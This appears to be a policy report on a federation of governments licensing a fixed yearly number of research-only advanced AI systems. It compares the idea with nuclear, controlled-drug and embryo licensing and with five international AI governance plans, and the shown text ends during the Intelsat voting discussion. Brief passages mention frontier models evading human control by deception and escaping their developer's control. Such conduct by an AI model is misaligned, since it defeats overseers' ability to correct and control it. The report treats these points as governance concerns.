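# Licensing Private Companies to Build a Limited Number of Advanced AI Systems: Ownership, Oversight and Accountability under a Federation of Governments

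## What is the model, and what are its parts?

Under one model for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a federation of governments licenses private companies to build a fixed number of advanced AI systems each year, for research only. The model has four parts: the federation, the licences it grants to private companies, the yearly number of systems, which the governments set, and the restriction to research.

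Interest in such arrangements comes from worry about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an early case for licensing, discusses models that might evade human control by deception, cause catastrophic harm through cyberattacks or let a non-expert make a biological weapon. It argues that such models are hard to regulate because dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse once a model is in wide use, and models spread fast. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes something closer to a joint scheme. Governments would approve AI development in advance, an international agency would harmonise national rules, and the United States and its allies would train frontier models together in a large project.

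### How a system is made

In a training run, a maker uses many chips to process a very large body of text and other material. The model predicts the next fragment, and the software compares the prediction with the real one, then adjusts a huge set of numbers, called weights, to reduce the error. When the run ends, the weights are saved as files. These files and the software needed to run them make up one system. To use the system, an operator loads the weights onto chips and starts an instance, which is one running copy. A single system can have thousands of instances running at once, all with the same weights.

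Makers usually go on to fine-tune a system, which means training it further, for a much shorter time, on chosen material. Fine-tuning changes the weights and can add abilities that the original lacked.

Training is the expensive step. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence (2025)*, a draft treaty, estimates that sixteen H100s, which are Nvidia chips for AI work, would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues cited 10^26 operations as the size of a training run that might exceed any before it. The same sixteen chips would need about 190 years to complete such a run. Runs of this size therefore need large data centres, which an inspector has some chance of finding.

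Copying an AI system costs almost nothing because a copy needs only storage space, whereas a second nuclear reactor takes roughly as much steel, concrete and skilled labour as the first. When Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023, it gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites in breach of Meta's terms, as Anderljung and colleagues recount. Thieves can also take weights before any release.

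Others can copy some of a system's ability without obtaining its weights. In March 2023 a Stanford group fine-tuned LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600. Later research suggested that the imitation fell short of the original. The need for chips also remains a partial check on theft, since frontier models seldom run on consumer hardware and a thief needs a data centre or a cloud account to make much use of one. Prices have changed considerably since 2023, but weights are still files that can be copied. In practice, a limit on the number of systems restricts training, but not how many instances run or where copies are kept.

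### The scheme with a part missing

In this invented example, six member states have formed a federation and given a common licensing body binding power over AI development on their territory. The licensing body has approved three companies as makers. Together, the companies may build eight systems a year, and they may use those systems only for research.

Without the federation, each of the six states would license on its own terms. A company refused a license in one state could train its system in another, and a government that kept strict terms would lose the work without reducing the risk. The same worry has come up in US politics. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar presented a bill to ban "superintelligence" (AI that exceeds human cognition across the board) and to pause other advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules.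 According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), Casar said that some people, including some in the tech industry, had pushed back on a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Belfield would put pressure on outside states by barring those without a certified regulatory regime from importing advanced chips.

The licence binds companies to the federation's limit of eight advanced AI systems. Without it, companies would build as they pleased, or the member states would have to build the systems themselves.

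The yearly limit on the number of systems is the least familiar part. Under ordinary safety licensing, every applicant that meets the standard gets a licence, and the total rises with the number of applicants. In the invented federation, which allows eight systems a year, the ninth application fails even if its safety case is as good as the other eight. The limit does not cap capability, because eight systems this year may be far stronger than eight last year. The draft *International Agreement* instead limits the operations used in training, which it describes as "relatively easy to define and measure", although it treats a limit on what the trained system can do as preferable. Counting systems also requires a decision about when a modified system becomes a new one. US legislators have already faced this question. In its summary of a House discussion draft, the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan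 lists "model weight", "material modification" and "substantial modification" among the terms that the law would have to define.

If the systems did not have to be built for research, their makers could sell access to anyone. The licensing body would then have to judge the risks of public release as well as those of building, and commercial revenue would start to influence how many systems are licensed each year. Even with the research requirement, "research" needs a definition, because it can mean studying the system itself, using it to study proteins, or using it to design its successor, and these carry very different risks.

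### Licences to develop and licences to deploy

Anderljung and colleagues distinguished two stages at which a government might require a licence. A company would need a development licence to build a model, and the conditions might include protecting the weights against theft, keeping a register of safety incidents, and assessing risk before each new training run. To release the finished model widely, the company would need a deployment licence, which it would get by meeting a set of safety standards, much as a drug maker must complete testing before it sells a drug.

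They argue for approval at the earlier stage because of what can happen before release. Someone may steal or leak the weights. Staff and paid testers already use the model, so development and deployment overlap. Some companies may never release a model and instead use it to produce intellectual property that they sell in other forms. A regulator that oversees development also learns about the technology sooner. Approval at the development stage is less common in other industries, but they cite the special certificates that experimental aircraft need in the United States as an example.

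This argument is close to decisive for a research-only scheme. If nobody intends a public release, a deployment licence would not apply, so all the control has to come from the development licence and its conditions on internal use (use inside the company that built the system). Anderljung and colleagues also noted that a government can license either the entity or the activity. The invented federation does both, approving three makers as fit to hold licences and separately permitting each of the eight systems.

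But they thought licensing was justified only for the highest-risk activities, where evidence pointed to possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They warned that it could overburden developers of 2023's systems and that regulation can strengthen incumbents. A scheme with three makers and eight places a year has that second problem from the start.

Under a licence, unlike a review, a company may not proceed until the authority approves. In comments on a proposed US framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that the government's evaluator would have to test each model before release but could not block it, and that a developer could release the model anyway if the evaluator missed a deadline. The Sanders–Casar bill is closer to a true licence. Roll Call reported that companies would submit plans before development and would need final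 approval before public deployment. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described a permitting process in which the head of the new department could define "advanced" AI, change the threshold as the technology changed, and demand complete access to a company's digital and physical infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI's memorandum *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* concluded that a robust regime for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new US legislation.

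### Licence, contract and shareholding

Licensing is one of several ways for governments to influence AI companies, and each gives them different powers. A licence allows a company to do something the law otherwise prohibits. The licensing authority can attach conditions to the licence and withdraw it, but it doesn't pay the company, receive an AI system or own any part of the company.

Under a procurement contract, the government is a customer. Sitaraman and Parek (2025), in *The Global Rise of Public AI*, call this approach "outsourced provision" and give speed as its main benefit, since the government acquires what companies have already built. The drawbacks they give are dependence on a few suppliers, further entrenchment of dominant firms, and a loss of the government's own understanding of the technology. A contract also binds only those who sign it, so a company that declines the government's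 money is still free to build advanced AI systems.

An equity stake makes the government a part-owner, with votes and a share of the profits. Sitaraman and Parek describe "state-corporate fusion" in countries where the state works through investment funds and state-owned enterprises, which they observe lets political leaders direct AI development closely. But a stake in one company does not stop its competitors, and a government that profits from a maker has a reason to grant that maker more licences. The invented federation could use all three instruments with the same maker, by licensing it, buying research from it and holding its shares, but would then have to keep those roles separate.

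### What "control" consists of

Control of an AI system consists of several rights. A licence can give each right to a different party, so several parties may share control of one system.

| Right | What it allows | How it can come apart from the others |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Keep the weights in one's own storage | A secure data centre can store weights that its operator may not run |
| Run | Start instances and use their output | A customer can use a system over a network and never hold the weights |
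| Copy | Make further copies of the weights | A licence can fix how many copies exist and where |
| Modify | Change the weights by fine-tuning or more training | A laboratory may have to use the system as delivered |
| Transfer | Hand the weights to another party | A maker may use a system that it may not pass on |
| Publish | Release the weights to everyone | A maker may share them with named partners and nobody else |
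| Delete | Destroy the weights, or order their destruction | A public authority can hold this right without holding the weights |
| Take the income | Keep the money that the system earns | An investor can have this and no say over use |

Other laws already divide rights this way. The US Federal Select Agent Program, which Anderljung and colleagues cite as a precedent, applies to most people who "possess, use, or transfer" certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, so a laboratory that only stores a sample still has to register.

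Suppose a university in one of the six member states wants to use a system built by a maker in another. The maker can run the system and send back the results without moving the weights. If the maker sends the weights instead, the university can in practice run, copy and modify them regardless of what its agreement allows, as happened with LLaMA. The right to publish is more drastic, because publishing the weights once permanently gives anyone with enough chips every physical power over them. An order to delete the weights works only if the authority knows where all the copies are, so its value depends on how strictly the licence has limited copying from the start.

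### The alternatives

Without a yearly limit or a requirement for prior permission, the scheme becomes private development under general rules. One example is a draft bill that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, has circulated in Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that large developers would test their models, publish safety plans and admit outside evaluators. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to persuade a federal judge. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* adds that no other agency could suspend a model's development,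 deployment or internal use, so the same strict conditions would apply to all three. One softer version is the voluntary framework for reviewing models before release that the US government was close to finishing in July 2026, although Hess's *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (2026) reported doubts about whether it was really voluntary.

An alternative is a single public project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project (2025)* examines a future in which a government has brought all work on artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly human breadth of ability) under its direct control. In the United States, the Defense Production Act might provide the power to do this, since it lets the executive compel companies to accept national defence contracts and control the distribution of essential materials. The paper suggests this could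 amount to a ban on frontier training anywhere else. A Senate bill reproduced on Congress.wiki lists "potential nationalization" among the forms of oversight for officials to develop. One project is easier to guard and count than eight systems at three companies, but its builder and supervisor answer to the same government, with no independent licensing body to refuse a request.

If the yearly number is zero, the scheme is a ban. Sanders and Casar's bill, which they summarise in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would prohibit any system that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. In September, the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. By November, Wilkins described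 an incoming Democratic majority and growing support for the bill, though the position of moderate Democrats was still uncertain. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), a think tank, called a ban "a profound mistake" that would sacrifice medical breakthroughs and productivity. A research-only licence partly answers that objection because medical work could continue, but it gives up most of the commercial gains.

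In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) questioned what proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves the process that produces better AI, would cover. He asked whether it would count if a company used a coding agent to improve its training pipeline, or let the agent run experiments and pick the best results. He was unsure what a ban would prohibit without an enforceable definition. The licensing scheme faces the same problem, because a licence to build an "advanced" system matters only if the federation forbids unlicensed work on such systems, and to do that it must define them.

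## How have governments licensed and rationed other dangerous products?

When the US Congress brought nuclear fuel under control in 1946, it had to define what the law covered. The law named plutonium and enriched uranium, and let a new Atomic Energy Commission add any other material that could release substantial energy through a chain reaction. In 1954 Congress made additions harder by requiring the President's written consent and a thirty-day wait while a congressional committee looked at the proposal. A federation could define "advanced" AI similarly, with a short list in the law and a restricted power to extend it.

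Governments later also required licences for nuclear fuel in Europe, drugs for research and human embryos. Their rules differed on who could make the material, how much they could make, who owned it and who carried out inspections.

### Nuclear power in the United States

The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set up a government monopoly on producing fissionable material. No private person could own a production plant, except for research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. Companies could still run the government's plants under contract. At least once a year, the President decided how much fissionable material the Atomic Energy Commission would produce.

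The Commission also owned all the fissionable material in the country. It compensated anyone who lost title under the law and could let them keep possession. Researchers could apply for some of the Commission's stock, though never enough for a weapon, and the Commission had a duty to distribute enough for "widespread independent research". It had to recall material from anyone who ignored its safety standards or used the material in a way they had not disclosed in their application.

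Congress also restricted knowledge. The 1946 law created a category of "restricted data", which covered weapons, the production of fissionable material and its use for power, and set penalties up to death for passing on such data with intent to injure the United States. In the draft AI treaty from If Anyone Builds It, *Article VIII* would similarly have an international body classify certain research, including work on better training methods and more efficient AI chips, as "controlled" or "banned". Both measures reflect the same reasoning, that controlling a plant or a data centre achieves less if the method for doing without it is public.

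In 1954 the U.S. Congress let private companies own reactors under licence but kept federal title to the fuel. It created separate licences for commerce and research. Commercial licences lasted up to forty years, and the Atomic Energy Commission could issue one only after finding in writing that the type of reactor was of "practical value" for industry. Research licences needed no such finding and covered medical therapy, general research, and work meant to demonstrate that a reactor could be commercially useful. The Commission had to regulate research as lightly as safety and defence allowed. In an AI scheme limited to research, a similar rule would apply the lightest regulation to everything the makers do.

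Congress did not limit the number of reactors, but the 1954 law rationed their fuel. Each year the President determined in writing how much special nuclear material (the law's name for plutonium and enriched uranium) the Commission would produce in its own plants and how much it could distribute. If applicants asked for more than was available, the Commission gave preference to the activities most likely to serve basic research and certain other national aims. A federation that limited chips or training operations would similarly ration what goes into AI systems, which would in turn limit how many could be built.

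A licence gave its holder no rights to the fuel beyond those it stated, and the holder could not transfer the licence without the Commission's written consent. A company first received a construction permit with a completion date, then a licence to operate once the finished plant matched its application. The people who ran the reactor needed their own licences. No company under foreign ownership or control could hold a reactor licence. A federation would have to rewrite that rule, since AI makers in one member state would probably have owners in another.

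Congress gave the Commission several ways to take over nuclear fuel and plants. After revoking a licence, it could immediately retake the fuel. It could also order that a plant keep running under Commission control if public need or the Commission's production programme required it. In cases it found extremely important to defence or public safety, it could seize fuel or enter and operate the plant before going through the usual administrative procedure. Once Congress had declared a war or national emergency, the Commission could suspend any licence and operate any licensed facility. The owner was entitled to compensation. An owner who rejected the Commission's figure after an emergency seizure received 75 per cent of it and could sue for more.

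The Atomic Energy Commission had an Inspection Division that gathered evidence on licensees, contractors and the Commission's own staff. For 1970, the Commission reported 627 inspections covering 189 reactors, or just over three for each. It took formal enforcement action after 2.9 per cent of its inspections of operating reactors, and did not modify, suspend or revoke any licence. The operators may have been careful, or the Commission may have been lenient because it also had a duty to promote atomic energy. Its inspectors also visited suppliers of reactor parts, including four of the five foreign companies then making pressure vessels for US plants. An AI licensing body might need similar access to chip manufacturers, many of which would be outside its territory.

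The 1954 design's line between research and commerce did not last. The Commission never made the finding of practical value required for commercial reactor licences, so utilities built and ran their power plants under the research section instead. This was legal because that section covered work "leading to the demonstration of the practical value" of a reactor. By the end of 1970, the Commission had indemnity agreements covering the operation of 22 power reactors. That December, the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-560* (1970) dropped the requirement for a finding. Plants that already had research licences could keep them, according to an editorial note to the US Code on CustomsMobile.

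For sixteen years, a growing commercial industry operated under research licences. A federation that lets makers "study the commercial potential" of their systems should expect the same result. It could avoid this by listing the permitted activities and forbidding sales, rather than relying on makers' stated intentions.

The other part was federal ownership of fuel, which ended in 1964. President Johnson called it "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry" in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (Johnson, 1964), and said that the government would keep the control it needed. The new law ended federal title to any material the government owned solely because of the 1954 ownership clause, according to the text on CustomsMobile. The change took several years. Under OpenJurist's *Title 42*, the Commission could supply fuel to licensed power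 reactors only by sale after 1970, and had to end its existing leases to them by the middle of 1973.

The U.S. Congress's *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) closed with a statement that private ownership did not reduce the Atomic Energy Commission's responsibility for defence and public safety. Licences, records and inspections continued. This is fairly good evidence that a government can control a dangerous material without owning it. Government ownership had still been useful, since a government has a simpler legal case for taking back its own fuel than for seizing someone else's.

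Nuclear licensing gives AI regulators an example of a physical point of control. Belfield argues that frontier training is even easier to locate than nuclear activity, because many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three companies, whereas each nuclear-related good on an international export control list has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He adds that the case would weaken if algorithms became much more efficient or developers could spread training over many sites.

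Inspectors cannot account for AI weights the way they account for radioactive material. A reactor uses up its fuel, and an inspector can weigh what remains and look for a gap. In 1970, licensees reported 42 losses of radioactive material and later recovered 19. Of the other 23, 15 were in places nobody could reach and eight were small quantities. Licensees could report these losses because the material was missing from where it should have been. Copying weights leaves the original file in place, so a maker could count its systems every day without noticing a theft.

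### Shared ownership in Europe

The European Atomic Energy Community, or Euratom, is the closest of these cases to a federation. Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany founded it by treaty in 1957. France wanted the Community to own nuclear materials and control their supply, while West Germany wanted more room for private industry. According to CVCE's *Euratom's monopoly over the supply of fissile materials*, the French delegation offered exceptions that would let a state buy elsewhere if Euratom's supplies were too small, too expensive or on worse terms than the world market. The dispute over ownership lasted until a summit in Paris in February 1957, where the leaders limited Community ownership to "special" fissile materials, essentially plutonium and enriched uranium, and excluded ordinary uranium ore.

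Under Article 86 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Community owns these materials, including those that a company produces or imports. Article 87 gives states and companies that have properly acquired them an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to safeguards, health rules and the Community's option to buy.

Under the financial rules, the Community's title to the fuel has little economic value. The Community does not pay for the fuel, use it or profit from it. If a power company imports enriched uranium worth €10 million, for example, the material becomes Community property, so an account in the Community's name credits the company with that amount. The account also debits the company by the same amount because the company keeps the material, and the two entries cancel. If the price later rises to €12 million,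 the company keeps the €2 million gain under Article 89, just as it would have borne any loss.

The Euratom Treaty sets no yearly quota and leaves the licensing of nuclear plants to national governments. Its main instrument of common control is the Euratom Supply Agency. Article 52 gives the Agency an option on nuclear materials produced in the member states and the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for materials from inside or outside the Community. Read alone, the article appears to make the Agency a central buyer that purchases Europe's nuclear fuel and shares it out.

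In practice, buyers and sellers find each other and agree their own terms. The Euratom Supply Agency describes a procedure in which the parties sign first and send it the contract within ten working days. The Agency then has ten working days to sign or refuse, unless it needs more information. If it refuses or adds conditions, it must give reasons, and the parties can take the decision to the European Commission. The Commission itself must authorise exports of nuclear material produced in the Community and supply contracts longer than ten years. For small quantities, a quarterly statement is enough, and for services such as enrichment, the parties only have to notify the Agency.

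The Agency has thus become more of a countersigning authority than a monopoly supplier. It still has some power, because it sees every substantial supply contract and can stop one. It must also by law ensure that all users have regular and equal access, and a similar duty in an AI scheme would matter to universities and smaller member states. But its ten-day review is hardly long enough for a technical investigation, and inspections are the main protection against misuse.

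The European Commission carries out that inspection. The *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* requires the Community to ensure that nobody diverts nuclear materials from their intended purpose. Its safeguards chapter gives Commission inspectors access at all times to the places, records and people they need to see. For a breach, the Commission can issue a warning, withdraw financial or technical help, take back nuclear material, or place a company under outside administration for up to four months. The state with jurisdiction over the company must agree on the administrator. In 1990 the Commission placed Advanced Nuclear Fuels, a German fuel maker, under administration after it sent enriched uranium abroad by mistake.

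Temporary administration is probably the most useful part of Euratom for an AI scheme. A licensing body could put its own administrator in charge of a maker for a fixed period without buying the company or permanently taking its systems. Countersignature would also work, since the licensing body could require its signature on every transfer of weights between a maker and a laboratory.

The "unlimited right of use and consumption" is harder to apply to model weights. A company uses up its nuclear fuel and must come back for more, so the right ends naturally. A maker given an unlimited right to use a set of weights would have it forever, and a title like the Community's would never matter again unless the federation set an expiry date on that right. The value account would help little, since nobody could tell from it how many copies the maker held.

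### Production quotas for research drugs in the United States

Each year, under the Controlled Substances Act of 1970, the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) sets the total amount of each drug in the two strictest legal classes, schedules I and II, that US manufacturers may produce in the next calendar year. It then divides that total into quotas for individual manufacturers. Companies that buy a drug to make tablets or other products need a separate quota for their purchases.

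The DEA must base the total on the country's estimated medical, scientific, research and industrial needs, plus lawful exports and reserve stocks. Manufacturers must also register. When the DEA considers a registration for these two classes, it must weigh under the Act the benefits of limiting bulk production to a number of establishments that can provide an adequate, uninterrupted supply under "adequately competitive conditions". US law therefore gives the DEA grounds to limit the number of makers as well as the amount they make. In most cases the manufacturer owns the drug, keeps detailed records and admits DEA inspectors to its premises.

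A yearly quota can change greatly, as the one for research cannabis did in 2014. The DEA had set the quota at 21,000 grams for 2013 and initially for 2014. In May 2014 it raised that year's quota to 650,000 grams, about 31 times as much, after the National Institute on Drug Abuse (NIDA), which supplied researchers, said it needed more. Later quotas also varied considerably.

| Year | US production quota for cannabis, in grams |
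|---|---|
| 2013 | 21,000 |
| 2014, after revision | 650,000 |
| 2018 | 443,680 |
| 2019 | 2,450,000 |
| 2020 | 3,200,000 |

The US Government Accountability Office also found in 2015 that the DEA had missed its own deadlines for setting quotas in every year from 2001 to 2014. A pharmaceutical company can often draw on stock while it waits. An AI company with a data centre ready would lose a lot of money with each month of delay, and would press the licensing body hard for a decision.

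Besides the quota, cannabis researchers had to contend with a single legal supplier. From 1968, the University of Mississippi grew all the cannabis that US scientists could lawfully study, under a federal contract that NIDA later ran. In 2001 Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, applied to become a second grower. He argued that the government's cannabis was of inadequate quality and hard for researchers to get. A DEA administrative law judge recommended approving his application in 2007, but the DEA refused it in 2009, and a federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2013.

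Sue Sisley, a physician who studied cannabis as a treatment for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder, complained publicly in 2017 about the material she had received. She described mould and a powdery product that barely resembled cannabis, and tests found a sample weaker than its label stated. She had no other supplier to switch to. Larger quotas did not help her, because the same university was still the only lawful grower in 2019 and 2020.

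The DEA said in 2016 that it would accept more growers, but about thirty applications were still pending in 2019, when Sisley's institute went to court to force a decision. In December 2020 the DEA issued a rule that opened cultivation to private applicants. The delay came partly from the 1961 Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs. Under that treaty, a state that permits cannabis growing must have a government agency buy the crop and take physical possession of it within four months of the harvest. NIDA's contract with a single university had been a simple way to comply, though US government lawyers disagreed over the years about how much the treaty required.

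Under the 2020 rule, private growers cultivate the cannabis and the DEA buys all of it. A grower and a researcher can agree on the supply beforehand, and the DEA then resells the cannabis. The DEA can take possession without moving the crop, by designating a secure store on the grower's site and controlling who has access. The first private growers received registrations in 2021.

This arrangement fits AI well. After a maker trained a system, the licensing body would take legal possession of the weights inside the maker's own data centre, and the maker would need the licensing body's agreement to open the store. Nobody would have to move the weights, which would avoid one opportunity for theft, and the licensing body would not need to build a data centre. However, the store would protect only the copies inside it, and the maker would already have had the weights throughout training.

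This history is also a reason to avoid relying on a single supplier. If a federation licensed only one maker, or allowed one maker to take the entire quota, and the system were poor or unsuitable, its researchers would be in Sisley's position, able to complain but unable to switch to another maker. Three makers offer some protection, provided that a laboratory can actually choose among them.

Grams of a drug are reasonably comparable from year to year, even if strength varies. A study also uses up its supply, so a researcher who needs another kilogram must ask the DEA again, and the DEA can refuse. But one delivery of model weights could support every later experiment. To keep the same chance to refuse, an AI licensing body would have to issue access keys that expire, or keep the weights itself and let researchers send queries.

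### Research on human embryos in the United Kingdom

Unlike the nuclear and drug laws, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 licenses each research project and sets a date by which the embryos being studied must be destroyed. Nobody in the United Kingdom may create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority. A research licence names the project, the premises and the person responsible for the work, and lasts at most three years, after which the laboratory must apply again.

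The Authority must be satisfied that the project is necessary or desirable for a purpose listed in the Act, such as increasing knowledge about serious disease or infertility, and that the research needs embryos. There is no national quota like the DEA's, but these tests can still produce a limit based on what each project needs. For AI, the licensing body might ask whether a researcher could answer the same question with an older or weaker system. If so, it would refuse to let the maker build a new one.

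The Act relies on consent and contains little about ownership. The people whose eggs and sperm created an embryo must agree in writing to its use in research, and they can withdraw consent until the laboratory has used it. A laboratory that has taken an embryo for a research project cannot use it for anything else, such as treating a patient. The Authority's inspectors visit the premises and examine records, and they can enter under a warrant if necessary.

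The Act's best-known limit is the 14-day rule. No licence can authorise anyone to keep or use an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak, an early band of cells that marks the beginning of the body's main axis. The Act treats the streak as appearing no later than 14 days after the process of creating the embryo began, not counting time in frozen storage. Parliament set this limit in the Act itself, so the Authority cannot grant an exception, however valuable the research. A person who breaks the rule can go to prison for up to ten years.

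For twenty-five years the limit barely restricted researchers, because no laboratory could keep an embryo alive long enough to reach it. In 2016, teams in Cambridge and New York grew human embryos for 12 to 13 days and ended the experiments to stay within the limit. Calls to extend it followed. In November 2024 the Authority itself recommended a new limit of 28 days, which only Parliament can enact. A limit is easier to agree on before anyone can reach it, which is one argument for writing an AI limit into law early. The later pressure suggests that a limit will be hardest to defend just when it begins to restrict work that people want to do.

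Project licences have also allowed contentious research to continue. In 2016 the Authority let Kathy Niakan's laboratory at the Francis Crick Institute in London edit genes in donated embryos to study early development. The laboratory already had a research licence, but it needed specific approval for the new technique. An AI licence could similarly require separate permission for each new kind of experiment. A laboratory approved to study how a system represents language, for instance, would have to apply again before using the same system to design a successor.

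Two developments have weakened the rule that the material must not be kept indefinitely. Researchers can take cells from an embryo and grow them into a stem cell line, which can multiply in the laboratory for years after the embryo is gone. The Authority requires laboratories to deposit a sample of each line in the UK Stem Cell Bank. Scientists have also learned to grow stem cells into structures that closely resemble early embryos. In 2024 these structures were outside the Act's definition of an embryo, and a group of British scientists and ethicists published a voluntary code to cover them.

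Both have close counterparts in AI. A maker could use a system's answers to train a smaller one, as the Stanford group did with an OpenAI model, and then delete the original on the required date. It could also design a system that falls just outside the legal definition but does nearly everything a licensed system does. A required end date would therefore also have to apply to systems trained on the first system's output, and the licensing body would need to keep a register of those too.

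An AI law could easily adopt the fixed term, the named project and the limit that no official can waive, but an end date would be harder to enforce. An embryo outside frozen storage dies once a laboratory stops caring for it, so inaction is enough to enforce the limit. A model's weights last as long as their storage does, so someone would have to erase every copy.

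## Which governments would decide, and would they stay in the scheme?

The United States hosted nearly three in four of the world's advanced clusters of AI chips in May 2025, according to the Carnegie Endowment, which puts this year's spending on clusters by the largest US technology companies at about $670 billion. A federation would license only a small part of the industry if the United States stayed out, but if it joined, the federation would have to accept its dominance or find a way to limit it.

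Five published plans differ on which governments would decide. Two would keep the United States in charge of a group of allies, two depend on a bargain between the United States and China, and one would hand all advanced AI development to a new international body.

### Five plans for joint control

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the new body, a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would ban all other training runs above a set size. The paper suggests 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 that Anderljung and colleagues cited the same year. Cloud companies would enforce the ban on their customers. Private companies could still build narrow systems, such as those that read medical images. The consortium would work in one heavily guarded facility in a neutral country,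 perhaps Singapore. Any state could join, but few people would have access to the most advanced research. The paper sets the politics aside and doesn't specify a voting rule or any other way for the consortium to make decisions.

Belfield proposes a public-private partnership that would begin under American leadership. The United States and allies such as the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would first agree on a pilot project and commit to buying the next generation of AI chips. They would then build a cluster and train one frontier model. If the pilot went well, they would pay for a larger cluster with each new generation of chips, roughly every one to two years, and later bring in the remaining private and national projects. In the last phase, the partnership would make agreements with adversaries, who might see some of its safety evidence but would not become members.

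Chip companies would sell their newest products to the partnership first, and possibly to nobody else for a time. Private developers would not be banned, and those outside the partnership could build smaller models or adapt the partnership's models. Companies that joined would contribute money and expertise and share in the profits. The partnership might also send finished model weights to licensed bodies in each member country, which could fine-tune them and sell access. Belfield compares this to a uranium enrichment plant that ships fuel to power stations under international inspection.

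Allies have a more formal role in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. The project's nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would pay one or more companies to carry out training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. Members would have to stop training frontier models outside the project. Under a version of the note with a full draft treaty, *An international project to develop AGI*, a member would need the project's approval to train a model using more than 10^27 operations.

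The draft *International Agreement* of November 2025, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the size of training runs and stop research that leads towards superintelligence. The coalition would not build AI systems itself. Existing systems could stay in use, and companies could train small ones.

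*AI 2040: Plan A* also depends on the United States and China. Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others wrote it for the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, and it was released in July (Axios, *First look*, 2026). It is a year-by-year story in which the two governments delay superintelligence until 2040. Without their action, superintelligence would arrive in 2030, according to the group's announcement, *AI 2040*. Kokotajlo explained on the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws* that the story assumes the US government follows the authors' advice. This assumption lets them work through the consequences in detail, but the story is not evidence that a government would take the advice.

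Under Plan A, the two countries find nearly all existing AI chips and move them into data centres that both can monitor. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by a contributor to the scenario, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would go on training systems in these centres and selling their services. They would work under a common limit on capability, which both governments would raise at the same time. Other countries would join later as observers with little or no vote, in return for access to the systems and a share of the wealth.

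| Plan | Members | Who decides | Private makers | Limit on production | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Any state that signs, perhaps led by the US and China | No voting rule | Narrow systems only | One permitted developer, and a ban elsewhere above a set training size | The consortium |
| Belfield's partnership | The US and its allies | The US government, after consulting the others | Partners in the project, or outsiders with older chips | The supply of new chips | The partnership, and possibly licensed bodies in member countries |
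| Forethought's project | Nine founders, and others that buy in | Votes by equity, with a further test for major decisions | Contractors, and investors without votes | Approval for the largest training runs | The founders, each with an encrypted part |
| Draft *International Agreement* | A coalition led by the US and China | The coalition's governments | Existing systems and small training runs | A cap on training operations | Their present holders |
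| Plan A | The US and China, with others as observers | Bargaining between governments | Training and sales in monitored data centres | A common ceiling on capability | The companies, inside those data centres |

Of the five proposals, Plan A treats private companies most like a licensing scheme would, since several compete under one set of rules. Forethought's project has the most developed voting rules. None of the five sets a yearly limit on the number of systems, although Belfield's partnership would in practice train about one frontier model per generation of chips.

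### Votes that follow money

Forethought's model is Intelsat, which ran the first worldwide network of communications satellites. Eleven countries set it up under interim agreements in August 1964. The American member, Comsat, was a private company created by the US Congress. It managed the satellites and began with 61 per cent of the investment and the votes. An important decision needed the votes of the largest member, Comsat, plus at least 12.5 percentage points from other members, so Comsat could block any such decision but could not pass one alone. Every member's share shrank as new countries joined, but the formula for dividing shares kept the American share just above half.

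Permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and reduced American control. Each member's investment and votes now rose with its use of the satellites, but no member could cast more than 40 per cent of the total vote. A substantive decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, from at least four board members, or the support of all but three board members, whatever their shares. The second route prevented one or two large users from blocking a decision that nearly everyone else supported. Comsat gave up managing the satellites by the end of the decade.

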